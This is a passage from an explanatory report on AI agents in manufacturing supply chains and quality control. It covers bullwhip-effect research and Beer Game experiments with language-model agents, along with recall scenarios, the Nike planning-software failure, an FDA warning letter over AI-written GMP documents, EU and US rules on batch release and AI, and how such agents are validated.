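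This arrangement also makes a wrong input easier to catch. Duan and colleagues' table lists each input with its value and unit. A planner who reads "lead-time deviation: 5 days" may remember last winter's three-week delay and question the figure, but is much less likely to object to a bare recommendation of 880 packs.

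## How do errors spread through supply chains with long lead times?

A wrong safety-stock setting affects more than one plant, because the bullwhip effect can enlarge the resulting orders at each supplier upstream. Quality errors move downstream in the goods, from the factory to the customer. A long lead time lets either kind of error grow for months before anyone sees the result.

### The Beer Game

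Business schools have demonstrated the ordering problem since the 1960s with the Beer Game, a board game from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they ship beer to the company below them and order more from the one above, except the factory, which decides how much to brew. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and a case owed to a customer costs $1. Orders and deliveries take weeks to arrive, the players are not allowed to talk to each other, and only the retailer knows what customers are buying.

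*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) analysed 11 games of a simulated beer supply chain, with 44 players ranging from undergraduates to senior executives. Customers bought four cases a week at first, then eight a week from week 5 onward. As this one change passed up the chain, factory orders rose to an average peak of 32 cases a week. Companies typically ran short, ordered heavily, and then had far too much beer when the deliveries arrived. The average team's costs were ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings.

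Sterman traced much of this to the supply line, the goods a player has ordered but not yet received. His model of how people order is

order = expected demand + a × (target − stock − b × supply line)

where a is the share of the gap that the player tries to close each week and b is the share of the supply line that the player takes into account. Someone with b = 0 behaves like a hungry diner who orders another meal each time the waiter passes, because the first one hasn't come yet. The average value of b was 0.34, so players overlooked about two-thirds of what was already on its way to them.

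One factory player ignored the supply line completely. When the distributor's orders rose from 4 to 20 cases, this player's orders rose from 4 to 50, and the factory later had 69 unwanted cases in stock. Another factory player counted the whole supply line and placed orders that varied less than their own distributor's.

Afterwards, most players blamed the customers. When they were asked to sketch what customers had bought, they drew a large wave, and some refused to believe that demand had changed only once. A company whose ordering agent causes swings could easily blame its customers too, and spend money on better forecasts. *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect* (Croson and Donohue, 2006) found that the swings remained even when every player knew the distribution of customer demand.

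### What a longer lead time does

Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, showed that an ordinary forecast can also make orders swing, even when buyers account for goods already on order. Suppose a retailer orders every week and forecasts weekly demand as the average of the last p weeks. Its stock target, which includes goods on order, is L weeks of forecast demand plus safety stock. L is the lead time plus one week, because the stock has to last until the following order arrives. Each week the retailer orders what it has just sold, plus or minus any change in the target.

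When a new week enters the average, the oldest week drops out. The forecast moves by the difference between the two divided by p, and the target moves L times as far. The weeks in between cancel out. Apart from changes in safety stock, this leaves

order = (1 + L/p) × demand in the newest week − (L/p) × demand in the week that drops out

If demand varies independently from week to week, the variance of orders is the variance of demand times the sum of the two squared weights:

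Var(orders) / Var(demand) ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

The ratio is a minimum because the safety stock also changes with each new estimate of how much demand varies. With a ten-week average and L = 2, the ratio is at least 1.48. With L = 12, it is at least 6.28, so orders swing at least two and a half times as widely as sales. If customers happen to buy 100 extra packs one week when L = 12, the next order rises by 220. Ten weeks later, when that week leaves the average, the order falls by 120.

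The formula is a guide to the effect of lead time rather than a forecast for a particular factory. *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information*, a set of lecture slides by the formula's co-author Simchi-Levi, lists its assumptions. Demand varies symmetrically around a steady average, and the retailer can return surplus goods for free, which real suppliers seldom allow.

Forecasting from a longer average of past sales makes orders vary less. With L = 12 and a full year of weekly sales, the lower limit on the ratio of order variance to demand variance drops from 6.28 to 1.57. But such a forecast takes half a year to reflect half of a real change in demand. An agent that sets its own forecast faces the same trade-off, and the language models in the newsvendor tests adjusted towards the latest figure even more than people do.

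Each additional company in the chain makes the swings in orders larger. Suppose a retailer and its supplier both have L = 12 and use a ten-week average. If the supplier forecasts from the orders it receives, the ratios multiply, and its orders vary at least 39 times as much as customer demand. If the retailer passes on its forecast of customer demand, Simchi-Levi's formula for shared information gives a ratio of about 17. Sharing data is well worthwhile, but large swings remain when lead times are long.

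### Agents take over the Beer Game

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all four players with AI agents. Each agent saw its own stock, backlog, latest order and latest delivery, then chose how many cases to order. The researchers compared the agents with more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played in teams under the same rules.

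In 20-week games, the best chain of agents, run by a small Qwen model, cost 652, which was 80 percent less than the student teams' average of 3,207. That chain had a budget cap and a central program that shared current customer demand with every agent. Without these two aids, it cost 728. The choice of model had the largest effect. A chain run by an older model, GPT-4o mini, cost 7,093, more than twice the student average.

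The student average is a weak benchmark, though, because a few disastrous games raise it. Among the 11 teams that counted, the median cost was 1,735 and the lowest was 696. The best agents' costs were 62 percent below the median team's, but only slightly below the best team's. GPT-5 mini without aids, at 2,142, was a third cheaper than the average team but more expensive than the median one. Students may be a fair stand-in for managers in this game, as Long and colleagues argue from earlier experiments, but a planner with ordinary planning software would be harder to beat than either.

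The same set-up also gave very different results from one game to the next. Long and colleagues ran each of three models through 30 games of 25 weeks, with the same customer demand and instructions every time. The coefficient of variation of the cost, which is its standard deviation divided by its average, was 26 percent for Qwen, 45 percent for GPT-5 mini and 52 percent for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-5 mini's chain cost 3,927 on average but 8,644 in its worst game. A company runs its supply chain only once, so its cost could be far from the average.

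### Agent bullwhip

Long and colleagues call the growth of these differences agent bullwhip. They measure it using the variance, across the 30 games, of the orders one company places in a given week, such as the wholesaler's orders in week 15. Agent bullwhip occurs if this variance is larger for companies further from the customer, or if it grows from week to week within the same company. Both happened in the Qwen games. In week 15, the retailer's orders hardly differed between games, while the distributor's and the factory's differed a great deal.

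The ordinary bullwhip effect compares orders over time within a single game. Agent bullwhip compares the same week across repeated games, so it can occur even when customers behave identically. The total variance of an order splits into two parts:

total variance = variance of the agent's average response to different demand + average variance of its decisions when demand is the same

Suppose an agent orders either 90 or 110 cases when demand is low, and either 190 or 210 when it is high, with all four equally likely. Its average order is 100 cases when demand is low and 200 when it is high, so the demand-driven variance is 50², or 2,500. Each order differs from its average by 10 cases, so the decision-driven variance is 10², or 100. Better demand data can reduce the demand-driven variance but not the decision-driven variance.

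To isolate the variation in orders caused by decisions, Long and colleagues ran games in which customers bought exactly four cases every week. Orders still varied, a little at the retailer and much more further up the chain. A simplified model shows how this happens. If an agent sets its target ten cases too high one week, it orders ten cases too many, and when the target returns to normal the next week, it orders ten too few. One random error therefore disturbs two orders, and the next company up reacts to both.

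### Voting, caps and training

A common remedy for inconsistent answers from a language model is to ask the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and with 100 answers for every order. Results still varied about as much from game to game, and extreme orders still occurred. Taking the median answer didn't help either.

Their explanation is that the agents have no sound ordering policy. The models overreact to backlogs and fail to account for orders already placed but not yet delivered, so sampling a hundred answers only repeats the same mistake. This explains the high costs better than the differences between games, since an agent that followed a bad policy exactly would fail in the same way each time. Some randomness must also remain after the vote. If 31 answers out of 100 are "12 cases" and 30 are "20 cases", another hundred answers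 may well reverse the result. Once one order differs, every later question contains different stock figures, and overreacting to them widens the gap between games.

A budget cap worked much better. It limited each agent's spending to an amount based on twice the total customer demand, which stopped panic orders after a stockout. In the 25-week games, the cap lowered Qwen's average cost by 22 percent, its worst cost by 45 percent and its coefficient of variation from 26 to 12 percent. In the shorter games, it cut costs by 25 percent for GPT-5 mini and 41 percent for Llama. These gains depend on a well-chosen limit. The researchers knew the total demand beforehand, but a factory has to estimate it. Demand in the Beer Game doubles, so a cap based on the opening weeks could have blocked orders that the chain needed.

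The largest improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task repeatedly and training makes the decisions that turn out well more likely. One Qwen model was trained on all four roles in simulated games with random demand. Four copies then ran the chain, each with only its own company's data.

| Qwen chain, 30 games of 25 weeks | Average cost | Worst cost | Coefficient of variation |
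|---|---|---|---|
| No cap or training | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Budget cap | About 1,240 | About 1,570 | 12% |
| Shared training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Training a separate model for each company on that company's own costs made the chain perform worse than it did with no training at all. Long and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a common goal. But in the successful version, training also scored each decision by the later costs of the company that made it, so pooling all four companies' experience in one model seems to have made the difference. This would be harder in real supply chains, where the companies usually have different owners who would have to share their data.

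More data did not always help the agents. Telling them the current customer demand cut costs by 7 to 38 percent, depending on the model. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of how much demand varied helped GPT-4o mini a lot, but the newer models did worse with this extra information than with the current figure alone.

All of these models are small or dated. The best one is listed as Qwen-3 4B in the study's text and as Qwen2.5 3B in a cost table, and either is tiny compared with the leading models of late 2026. The exact percentages probably don't carry over to those models, but any company can repeat the measurement by running its own agent 30 times on the same past demand and checking how much the orders differ.

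### A storm warning that may be wrong

The typhoon experiment by Joo and colleagues used much newer models, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI. In its version of the Beer Game, an importer receives goods from an overseas factory through a port and sells them to a wholesaler, who supplies a retailer. Customers buy four units a day on average. On day 11 a warning gives a 50 percent chance that a typhoon will close the port. On day 15 an update raises the chance to 70 percent or lowers it to 30. On day 16 the authorities announce whether the port will close. If it does, it stays closed from day 17 to day 19.

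An order takes four days to arrive, so only the importer's orders from days 11 and 12 can get through before the port closes. A three-day closure would delay about 12 units, and a 50% chance of that suggests holding six extra units. In Joo and colleagues' benchmark, conventional ordering software adds this extra stock at the importer only.

The warning did little to reduce costs, even for the benchmark. Across 1,000 simulated demand patterns, adding half the suggested stock lowered the expected cost by about 1 percent, and adding all of it saved nothing. If the wholesaler and retailer also stocked up, they used up the importer's stock just before the port closed, and costs rose.

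The agents faced ten of these demand patterns, each with and without warnings. The table shows how they reacted. The cost column weights each outcome by its probability, including those where the storm turns away.

| Model running the chain | Extra orders, as a multiple of the benchmark's | Change in expected cost due to the warning | Demand patterns with higher cost | Share of supply line taken into account |
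|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.9 to 1.1 | +3% | 5 of 10 | 69–90% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.8 to 2.3 | +4% | 7 of 10 | 47–80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3 to 3.9 | +7% | 10 of 10 | 52–84% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.4 to 2.7 | +16% | 10 of 10 | At most 27% |

The warning raised the average cost of every chain that agents ran. The increase is clear for the two Anthropic models, but for the two OpenAI models it could be due to chance, since ten demand patterns are too few to detect a small effect. False alarms caused between 44 and 90 percent of the added cost, because the agents could not cancel the extra orders after the storm had turned away. On average, none of the chains benefited from the warning even when the port did close.

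Sonnet's chain lost the most, although Opus placed more extra orders, because of who ordered and when. Sonnet's wholesaler kept buying from the importer before and during the closure, and the importer's backlog tripled. The importer also ordered more while the port was shut, when nothing could arrive. Sonnet took even less of the supply line into account than Sterman's players did, and its retailer and factory tended to order more when more was already on the way.

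These results are in some ways better than those of the older models. In normal weather, all four chains passed on smaller swings than they received from customers, so the ordinary bullwhip effect was absent. Terra's chain cost only 4 percent more than the benchmark. But Joo and colleagues asked for each decision only once, so their experiment doesn't measure how much the new models vary between runs. They also set the models to a low level of reasoning and tried only one wording of the instructions.

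The study suggests that before a company lets an agent place its orders, it can check whether the agent orders less when more goods are already on the way. This check matters more as lead times grow. The importer in the experiment had two days in which a warning was useful, but a plant with a three-month lead time has none, because everything it orders in response to a storm warning arrives long after the storm.

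### One wrong specification and 24 batches

An agent can repeat the same quality error in every batch, so the error can do damage even if it doesn't grow from company to company. Suppose the tablet plant makes three batches of powder a week and presses them into tablets within days. An agent that checks the powder retrieves an old specification, which allows 3 percent moisture when the current limit is 2 percent. The tablets look fine and pass their release tests, but damp tablets can break down early. After eight weeks, an investigator looking into complaints about crumbling finds that the agent used the old limit. By then the agent has applied it to 24 batches. If the plant packs each batch for two countries, 48 lots of finished packs are affected.

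The number of affected batches is the number of batches per week times the number of weeks until somebody notices the error. If only a patient complaint can first reveal the error, noticing it takes at least as long as the powder takes to reach a patient. A second person comparing the limit with the approved specification once a week would have caught the error after about three batches.

To find the affected packs, the plant needs its batch genealogy, the record of which materials went into which batches and where the finished goods went. An investigator traces back from the crumbling tablets to the powder, the ingredient lots, the machines and the specification, then traces forward from every batch with the same fault to all the packs made from it and the wholesalers and pharmacies that received them. The US GMP rules support both steps, since batch records must show the ingredient lots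 and the manufacturer must be able to find out quickly where it sent each lot.

Affected batches aren't necessarily bad. Suppose the plant looks up the 24 moisture readings and finds that 18 were below 2 percent anyway. It can then limit the recall to the remaining six batches of powder and 12 lots of packs. This works only if the agent stored the measured value and the version of the specification it used. If it recorded only "pass", the plant has to retest samples it has kept or recall all 48 lots.

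A missing link in the genealogy also makes the recall larger. Operators might add leftover powder from one batch to the next, which spreads a fault without anyone repeating the error. If they don't record it, the investigator can't tell how far the fault spread. Bulk goods such as flour or milk have this problem all the time, because deliveries mix in the same silo or tank. Makers of cars and electronics can often trace faults more precisely by linking each finished product's serial number to the lots of its critical parts.

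An agent can search these records much faster than a person. It should start by holding everything that might be affected and let the quality unit narrow the list.

### Replacing what is gone

Safety stock gives little protection in a recall, and the formula used to set it does not allow for defects in the stock itself. Warehouses ship the oldest packs first, so the packs left on the shelf are the most recent production, which is what a newly discovered error has affected. The tablet plant sells 100,000 packs a month and keeps another 100,000 as safety stock. If the last eight weeks of production, about 185,000 packs, are all suspect, the whole safety stock is on hold along with the suspect packs already in pharmacies.

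Suppose the plant corrects the limit at once and needs three weeks to make, test and release new tablets. During that time it falls about 70,000 packs short. After that, normal production covers only normal sales. Making up the shortfall takes extra ingredient, which the plant has not ordered yet and which has a lead time of three months. A supplier might deliver sooner, but the quality unit still has to test the ingredient.

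The recall can then cause its own bullwhip effect. Pharmacies that return packs will order replacements, which look like new demand in the sales data. Suppose a wholesaler normally sells 700 packs a week and uses the earlier forecast, with L = 12 and a ten-week average. If pharmacies order 500 replacement packs in one week on top of its normal sales, the wholesaler's next order rises from 700 to 1,800. Ten weeks later it drops to 100. Orders to the factory surge and then collapse, although patients take as many tablets as before. An ordering agent needs data on which sales are replacements, but this is usually held in the quality system, not the planning system.

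### Nike's shoe orders

Nike had a similar problem in 2000 and 2001, with conventional planning software instead of AI agents. It had bought programs from i2 Technologies to forecast demand and plan production. According to CIO's *Nike Rebounds*, the two programs stored data in different formats, and Nike had customised them heavily to work with its older systems. In June 2000 the errors reached the factories in Asia. The software left out some orders and duplicated others, so the factories made thousands too many of one basketball shoe and too few of another.

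The way Nike introduced the software also contributed to the errors. i2 blamed Nike's customised installation, not the software itself. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Nike Accuses i2 of Being a Bad Fit* reports that some orders went into both the old and the new system. An agent that places orders while planners still use their usual software could create duplicates in the same way.

Nike's planners had no good way to notice the problem. CIO reports that the forecasting program deleted order data six to eight weeks after entry, so planners could no longer look up what they had asked each factory to make. Nike's manufacturing cycle was nine months, so the record of an order could be gone long before the shoes arrived.

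Nike says it had fixed the faults by November 2000, but the financial damage came afterwards. Nike (2001) reported surplus products, shortages and late deliveries in the half of its financial year that began in December. Net income from December to February was $97.4 million, a third less than a year earlier. Nike also reported weaker demand for its shoes in the United States, so the software was not the only reason for the fall. CIO puts the lost sales at more than $100 million.

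Nike later moved its short- and medium-term shoe planning to a system that relied more on actual orders and less on forecasts, and had people check whether the computer's plans made sense. In the meantime, it dealt with the shortages by having shoes made at the last minute and flown in. The surplus was harder to fix. The Los Angeles Times' *With Big Software Projects, Firms Find Haste Makes Waste* reports that Nike had made five million pairs of spring shoes without orders and expected to need six to nine months to sell its excess stock.

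## Who must answer for an agent's decision, and what do the rules allow?

Drug law reserves the decision on each batch for particular people, and the manufacturer stays responsible for their work whatever software they use. A drug maker and the vendor of an AI agent could blame each other for a bad decision, as Nike and its software supplier did when Nike's shoe orders went wrong, but the outcome of that dispute wouldn't change who answers to the regulator.

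### Who may release a batch

In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit* (2019) and eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review* require the quality unit to review batch records and to approve or reject batches. The unit must also approve or reject drugs that another company makes under contract.

The US rules give this duty to a unit rather than a named individual, but the signature requirements weaken any argument that an agent set up and monitored by the unit can approve batches on its behalf. Under the FDA's rules on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, each electronic signature must belong to one individual whose identity the company has verified. An agent has no such signature, and if it used an employee's, the record would attribute the agent's decision to that person.

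The European Union's rules are even stricter. Its medicines directive, 2001/83/EC, requires the Qualified Person to have a university-level education in a subject such as pharmacy, medicine or chemistry, and normally two years of practical experience. Under the current version of Annex 11, release software should let only Qualified Persons certify a batch and should record who did so. If an agent prepared the batch file badly, the Qualified Person must justify relying on it. National authorities can suspend Qualified Persons who neglect their duties.

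American executives can't delegate responsibility away either. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodents in a food warehouse, although he had left the cleaning to subordinates. He was convicted under the statute that also governs medicines. An executive can escape conviction by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation, which would be hard for someone who chose to rely on an AI agent.

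### The Purolea letter

Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records, which are the standard instructions for making each product. FDA investigators inspected the plant in October 2025. A warning letter of April 2, FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab MARCS-CMS 722591* (2026), cited the company for failing to check that these documents were accurate and met the GMP rules.

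Purolea had also sold drugs without process validation, the evidence that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. When the investigators raised this, the owner said she hadn't known it was required because the AI agent had never told her.

If Purolea resumes production and uses AI for GMP work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". This review would help with a wrong specification, because the reviewer has a document to check, but much less with the missing validation. A reviewer reading the agent's output would notice a missing requirement only if they already knew the rules well enough.

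The Purolea case is weak evidence about agents in a well-run plant. Investigators found insects, filth and leaves, and a loading door that opened the production area to the outdoors. Purolea released products without testing them for microbes, and its quality unit did not ensure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. The company also sold unapproved drugs for shingles and genital herpes. The FDA would have had ample grounds for a warning letter even if Purolea had never used AI. Purolea also used its agents only to write documents, and there is no suggestion that an agent released a batch.

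The FDA addressed the letter to one company but based its demand on rules that apply to every US drug maker. Read literally, the demand covers all GMP work, including a minor deviation that an agent closes without approval. The FDA's examples were procedures and specifications, so it may not have meant to include the routing of deviations. A company that lets an agent close deviations alone would be taking a legal risk by relying on that narrower reading.

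The FDA also reminded Purolea that it regards contractors as extensions of the manufacturer. The agency did not mention AI vendors in that reminder, but a drug maker that remains responsible for an outside laboratory's work probably cannot pass responsibility to a software supplier.

### What draft Annex 22 would allow

European regulators have proposed to restrict which kinds of model can be used, as well as who can approve their work. The European Medicines Agency's inspectors wrote the July 2025 draft of Annex 22 in cooperation with PIC/S, according to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*. For critical applications, the draft would allow only models that stay fixed during use and give repeatable outputs, and it excludes generative AI and language models by name.

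A camera system that sorts good vials from bad ones could meet both conditions, but most of the agents in this report could not, because they contain a language model. Drapeau points out that the draft never uses the word "agent", so a company has to classify an agent by its parts. The draft would allow language models in non-critical work as long as qualified staff are responsible for making sure the output is suitable.

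Much therefore depends on what counts as critical. The draft's test is whether the use has a "direct impact" on patients, products or data. The text better supports treating an agent that recommends releasing a batch as critical, even when a Qualified Person makes the decision. A vendor would argue that the person's decision makes the agent's impact indirect. However, the draft includes clauses for critical models whose output goes to a human decision-maker, and these would have little purpose if human review always made a use non-critical. Treating this use as critical would rule out a language model that recommends a disposition.

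The answer is less clear for an agent that only lists possible problems in a batch record. If reviewers read just the list, the agent's impact is hard to call indirect.

### Repeatable models or acceptable risks?

The regulators argue for repeatable models because their test results are more informative. Suppose a language model overlooks a particular deviation in one run out of 50. A tester who runs that record ten times has an 82 percent chance of seeing no error. A repeatable model either finds the deviation every time or misses it every time, so one run is enough for that record. An inspector who later doubts a decision can also run the same model on the same data and get the same result.

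Keeping the model unchanged also matters because, as Drapeau explains, a validation test is evidence about later decisions only if the system is still essentially the same. A manufacturer that rents a language model over the internet may not know when the supplier changes it. The manufacturer also can't inspect the training data, so it can't prove that the model has never seen the test cases.

These are good reasons to distrust a language model's test results, but repeatability gives less protection than it seems to. It means only that identical inputs get identical answers, and no two batch records are identical. A repeatable model might catch a deviation in one record and miss it in the next because an operator worded it differently. It can also be wrong in the same way every time. The European drug maker in Bhandari's column had trained its deviation tool on data from a sterile plant and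 then also used it at a packaging site. According to Pharmaceutical Online, the tool looked for words such as "sterile", didn't find them, and always rated that site's deviations medium or low, although some should have been high.

A company can also make a language model's outputs much more repeatable by running a fixed copy on its own computers and always taking the most probable next piece of text. The draft would still exclude the model by name, which suggests that the drafters were worried about more than varying outputs.

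Industry wants regulators to judge an AI system by what it does and how much harm it could cause. IFPMA calls the draft annex's wording very prescriptive and restrictive. It wants regulators to build on existing risk management rules and add new ones only for hazards those rules don't cover. It also fears that countries outside the EU will adopt the annex through PIC/S. The engineering society ISPE asked regulators to allow and support advanced AI models in critical applications.

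The best argument on this side is that drug makers already control things that vary. Drapeau's example is potency tests that use living cells. The results differ from run to run, so laboratories set limits on the variation and monitor it. People vary too, so manufacturers train them, check their work and make someone accountable for the decision. IFPMA adds that regulators may hold software to a higher standard than people because software is less familiar.

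Banning models by type can also block uses that would make a plant safer. Enveda's checker, for example, found problems that human reviewers had missed. Under the strict reading of the draft, a plant might have to do without such a tool, even if it could only add findings to the reviewers' list, not remove them.

Industry is right that repeatability is a poor measure of risk. Judging an agent by risk requires knowing how often it misses a bad batch, and nobody has published that figure for realistic batch records. Until someone does, the case for letting language models raise problems in critical work is much stronger than the case for letting them dismiss any.

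### The wait for a final text

The regulators have moved towards industry's position, though they haven't committed to it. The consultation ran from July 7 to October 7, 2025, and drew about 1,300 comments. At a February meeting summarized in EMA (2026), industry associations asked to be allowed to use language models in critical applications under a robust risk framework. The regulators replied that they had no position yet.

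By May, the drafters were openly considering a change. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the agency's group of manufacturing inspectors, said in an interview for *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (O'Connell, 2026) that the drafters would have to decide whether the text could focus on a model's impact and how to reduce the risks, rather than on whether the model is deterministic.

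The agency then held a workshop on June 30 and July 1, 2026, with a public first day and a closed second day for the drafting group. The event's web page, EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, includes questions that are still undecided. The agency asked whether guardrails can reliably stop invented data and wrong recommendations, and how they can stay effective when the underlying model changes. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough, and batch release is an obvious candidate.

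EMA invited academics, other regulators and industry experts to its Annex 22 workshop, though the *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers for three industry and professional associations as the leads on all six topics. These speakers know the factories best, but they also represent companies that want to use the technology, so the drafters will need evidence from other sources too.

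The agency expected the workshop to produce a report, but there is no sign of one yet. In February the agency expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting on June 16, give early 2027. The later date fits EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026), under which the inspectors are due to hand a final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026. On November 4, Pharmaceutical Online still described the annex as a consultation draft.

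A company planning an agent today can't know whether the exclusion will remain. It can build the agent in separate parts, so that the agent still works if the language model is only allowed to gather information and a fixed rule or repeatable classifier has to do the rest.

### When is factory AI "high-risk" under the AI Act?

The EU's AI Act applies across industries and sets its strictest requirements for permitted systems that it classes as high-risk. Suppliers of these systems must manage risks, build in logging and make human oversight possible, and companies that use the systems must assign competent people to oversee them.

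An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, if the product needs an outside assessment before sale. Or it may serve a purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring staff, assessing people's credit or keeping the electricity supply safe. In 2026, amendments from the Digital Omnibus package postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The software company IntuitionLabs gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the Annex III uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in Annex I products. Most of the Act's other rules have applied since August 2, 2026.

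The general medicines directive is not among the laws in Annex I, so an agent that recommends releasing a batch of tablets does not become high-risk that way. Annex I does cover medical devices, but an agent that reviews a pacemaker's production records is not part of the pacemaker, so it does not become high-risk that way either. It is odd that software that helps decide whether a medicine is safe to sell can fall outside the high-risk class, but lawmakers left medicines manufacturing to its own rules. In June, according to EMA, Commission staff still had to work out what the Digital Omnibus meant for medicines regulation.

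Escalation routing could become high-risk under Annex III, which covers AI that assigns tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits, or that monitors and evaluates their performance. An agent that sends a deviation to whoever is on duty should not be covered. An agent that picks investigators by how quickly or accurately they closed earlier cases may well be. A system that scores reviewers on how often they accept an agent's suggestions may also be covered, even if the company introduced it to check that human oversight was effective.

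### Machines and injured customers

The EU's new Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from January 20, 2027. It mainly protects the people around a machine, so it matters most for agents that change process settings. Software can count as a safety component. If a safety function relies on machine learning and its behaviour can evolve, an outside body must assess it before sale. A system that stops the tablet press when it detects a hand inside could need this assessment, while one that only adjusts tablet weight normally would not.

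A plant can also take on the manufacturer's duties by accident. Suppose it connects an agent to an older press and lets the agent raise the speed beyond what the maker planned for, so that the press now needs an extra guard. That can be a "substantial modification", which makes the plant legally the manufacturer of the modified machine. A fixed speed limit outside the agent avoids the problem. (The overlap between machinery law and the AI Act was in dispute during the 2026 amendments, so machine builders need to check the amended text of both.)

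The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers compensation for harm from defective products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for EU countries to write it into national law. Injured people have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. That was already true of medicines. If a contaminated batch makes a patient ill, the drug maker is liable whether a person or an agent overlooked the contamination.

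Under the directive, software, including AI, now clearly counts as a product too, so a patient could in principle sue the agent's vendor. In practice this would be harder than suing the drug maker, because the patient would have to link a fault in the software to a batch that a quality unit then approved. No court has yet had the chance to decide such a case under the new rules.

Evidence also becomes easier to obtain. Once an injured person has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the agent's logs. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. A drug maker should therefore expect outsiders to read its agent's logs, including any warnings that staff ignored.

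A company can't use the directive to recover its own business losses. If a vendor's agent wrongly rejects ten good batches, the drug maker has to rely on its contract with the vendor, which may cap the vendor's liability well below the value of the batches.

### Who answers for a stock level?

An agent that sets safety stock falls outside most of these laws, even though an empty shelf can harm patients.

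| Law | Does it cover an agent that sets safety stock? |
|---|---|
| US GMP rules | Not directly: the quality unit approves products and procedures, not stock levels |
| Draft Annex 22 | Probably not: the stock level doesn't change the medicine, and a shortage harms patients only indirectly |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | No: Annex III covers supplies such as water and electricity, but not medicines |
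| Machinery Regulation | No: the agent performs no safety function in a machine |
| Product Liability Directive | The software is a product, but a patient who went without medicine would have to prove that a defect in it caused the harm |

The company must still answer for the result of an agent's decision. Under the EU's medicines directive, companies that market a medicine must, within the limits of their responsibilities, ensure a continuous supply that meets patients' needs. They must also normally warn the authorities at least two months before an interruption. In the United States, makers of life-supporting and certain other drugs must notify the FDA six months before an expected interruption, or as soon as they can.

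Some countries go further and set minimum stocks. France generally requires two months' supply of medicines it considers of major therapeutic interest. If the tablet plant sells 10,000 packs a month there, it needs 20,000 packs for France alone, even if the past year was stable. An agent that optimises stock across Europe might treat those packs as surplus and send them elsewhere. A legal minimum like this belongs in a guardrail, because the agent should not weigh it against storage costs.

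These duties cover the supply of a medicine, not how a company plans it. No regulator has to approve the agent, and regulators may not ask about it until the medicine has run out. If a medicine has no substitute, the company would do well to name someone to approve every cut in safety stock, although the law doesn't require it.

### Cars and aircraft parts

Makers of car parts answer to their customers for most disposition decisions. Car makers generally require suppliers to hold a certificate under IATF 16949, the industry's own quality standard. It builds on the general standard ISO 9001, which requires records to show who authorised a product's release. A supplier needs the customer's permission before shipping or repairing parts that differ from the approved design. The supplier's agent can prepare the request, but only the customer can approve it.

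The customer may also have a say in whether the supplier uses an agent. Under the car industry's procedure for approving parts, suppliers must notify the customer of certain process changes, which can include a new inspection method. Replacing inspectors with an AI system could well count as such a change. A supplier that doesn't notify the customer may not break any law, but it could lose its certificate or the contract.

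In aerospace, both contracts and law govern who must approve a defective part. AS9100, the industry's quality standard, and Boeing's rules for its suppliers both require whoever is responsible for the design to approve any repair or "use as is" decision. If the part departs from the contract, the customer must agree too. Aviation law also requires a release certificate for many parts, and in Europe the manufacturer must authorise each person who signs it. An agent at a bracket supplier could therefore recommend "use as is", but before the part could fly, an engineer with design authority and sometimes the customer would have to approve the decision, and an authorised person would have to sign the release.

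## How is an agent tested before it is allowed to decide?

Before an agent changes a live record, whoever signs for its work needs evidence that it is reliable. To gather this evidence, a company writes down what the agent is for, decides what result would be good enough, collects test cases and runs the tests. It then runs the agent on live data without letting its decisions take effect, and finally releases it for a small part of the job.

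Draft Annex 22 covers the steps up to the test. It would keep language models out of critical work, but its testing clauses are a useful checklist for any agent that handles quality decisions. For example, an agent at the tablet plant might read each new deviation report and propose classifying it as minor, major or critical.

### Intended use and subgroups

PIC/S asks for a detailed description of the task and the inputs the model will receive, including rare variations and likely errors. For the deviation agent, those inputs include one-line notes from the night shift and reports with a mistyped batch number. An expert in the manufacturing process must take responsibility for the description, and the company must approve it before acceptance testing starts.

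The description of what the agent does has to be narrow enough to test. A tester can check whether the agent "proposes a class for deviations from the tablet presses at this site and passes everything else to a person", but "helps with deviations" is too vague because no test result could prove it false.

The company then divides the inputs into subgroups, such as sites, machines, products or degrees of severity, and tests each one. This could have exposed the fault in the European drug maker's tool, which underrated deviations from a packaging site. If that site had a tenth of all serious deviations and the tool missed every one, but caught 95 percent elsewhere, its overall catch rate would still have been almost 86 percent. According to Pharmaceutical Online, the drug maker noticed the problem only when it compared a few months of classifications by site. It now requires a formal change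 and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site outside the tool's training data.

### What result is good enough?

The company chooses its measures and pass marks before the test, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the result. For a model that accepts or rejects products, PIC/S suggests measures such as sensitivity (the share of bad items it catches) and specificity (the share of good items it passes). The pass marks can differ between subgroups, so a plant might require much higher sensitivity for sterile products than for cartons.

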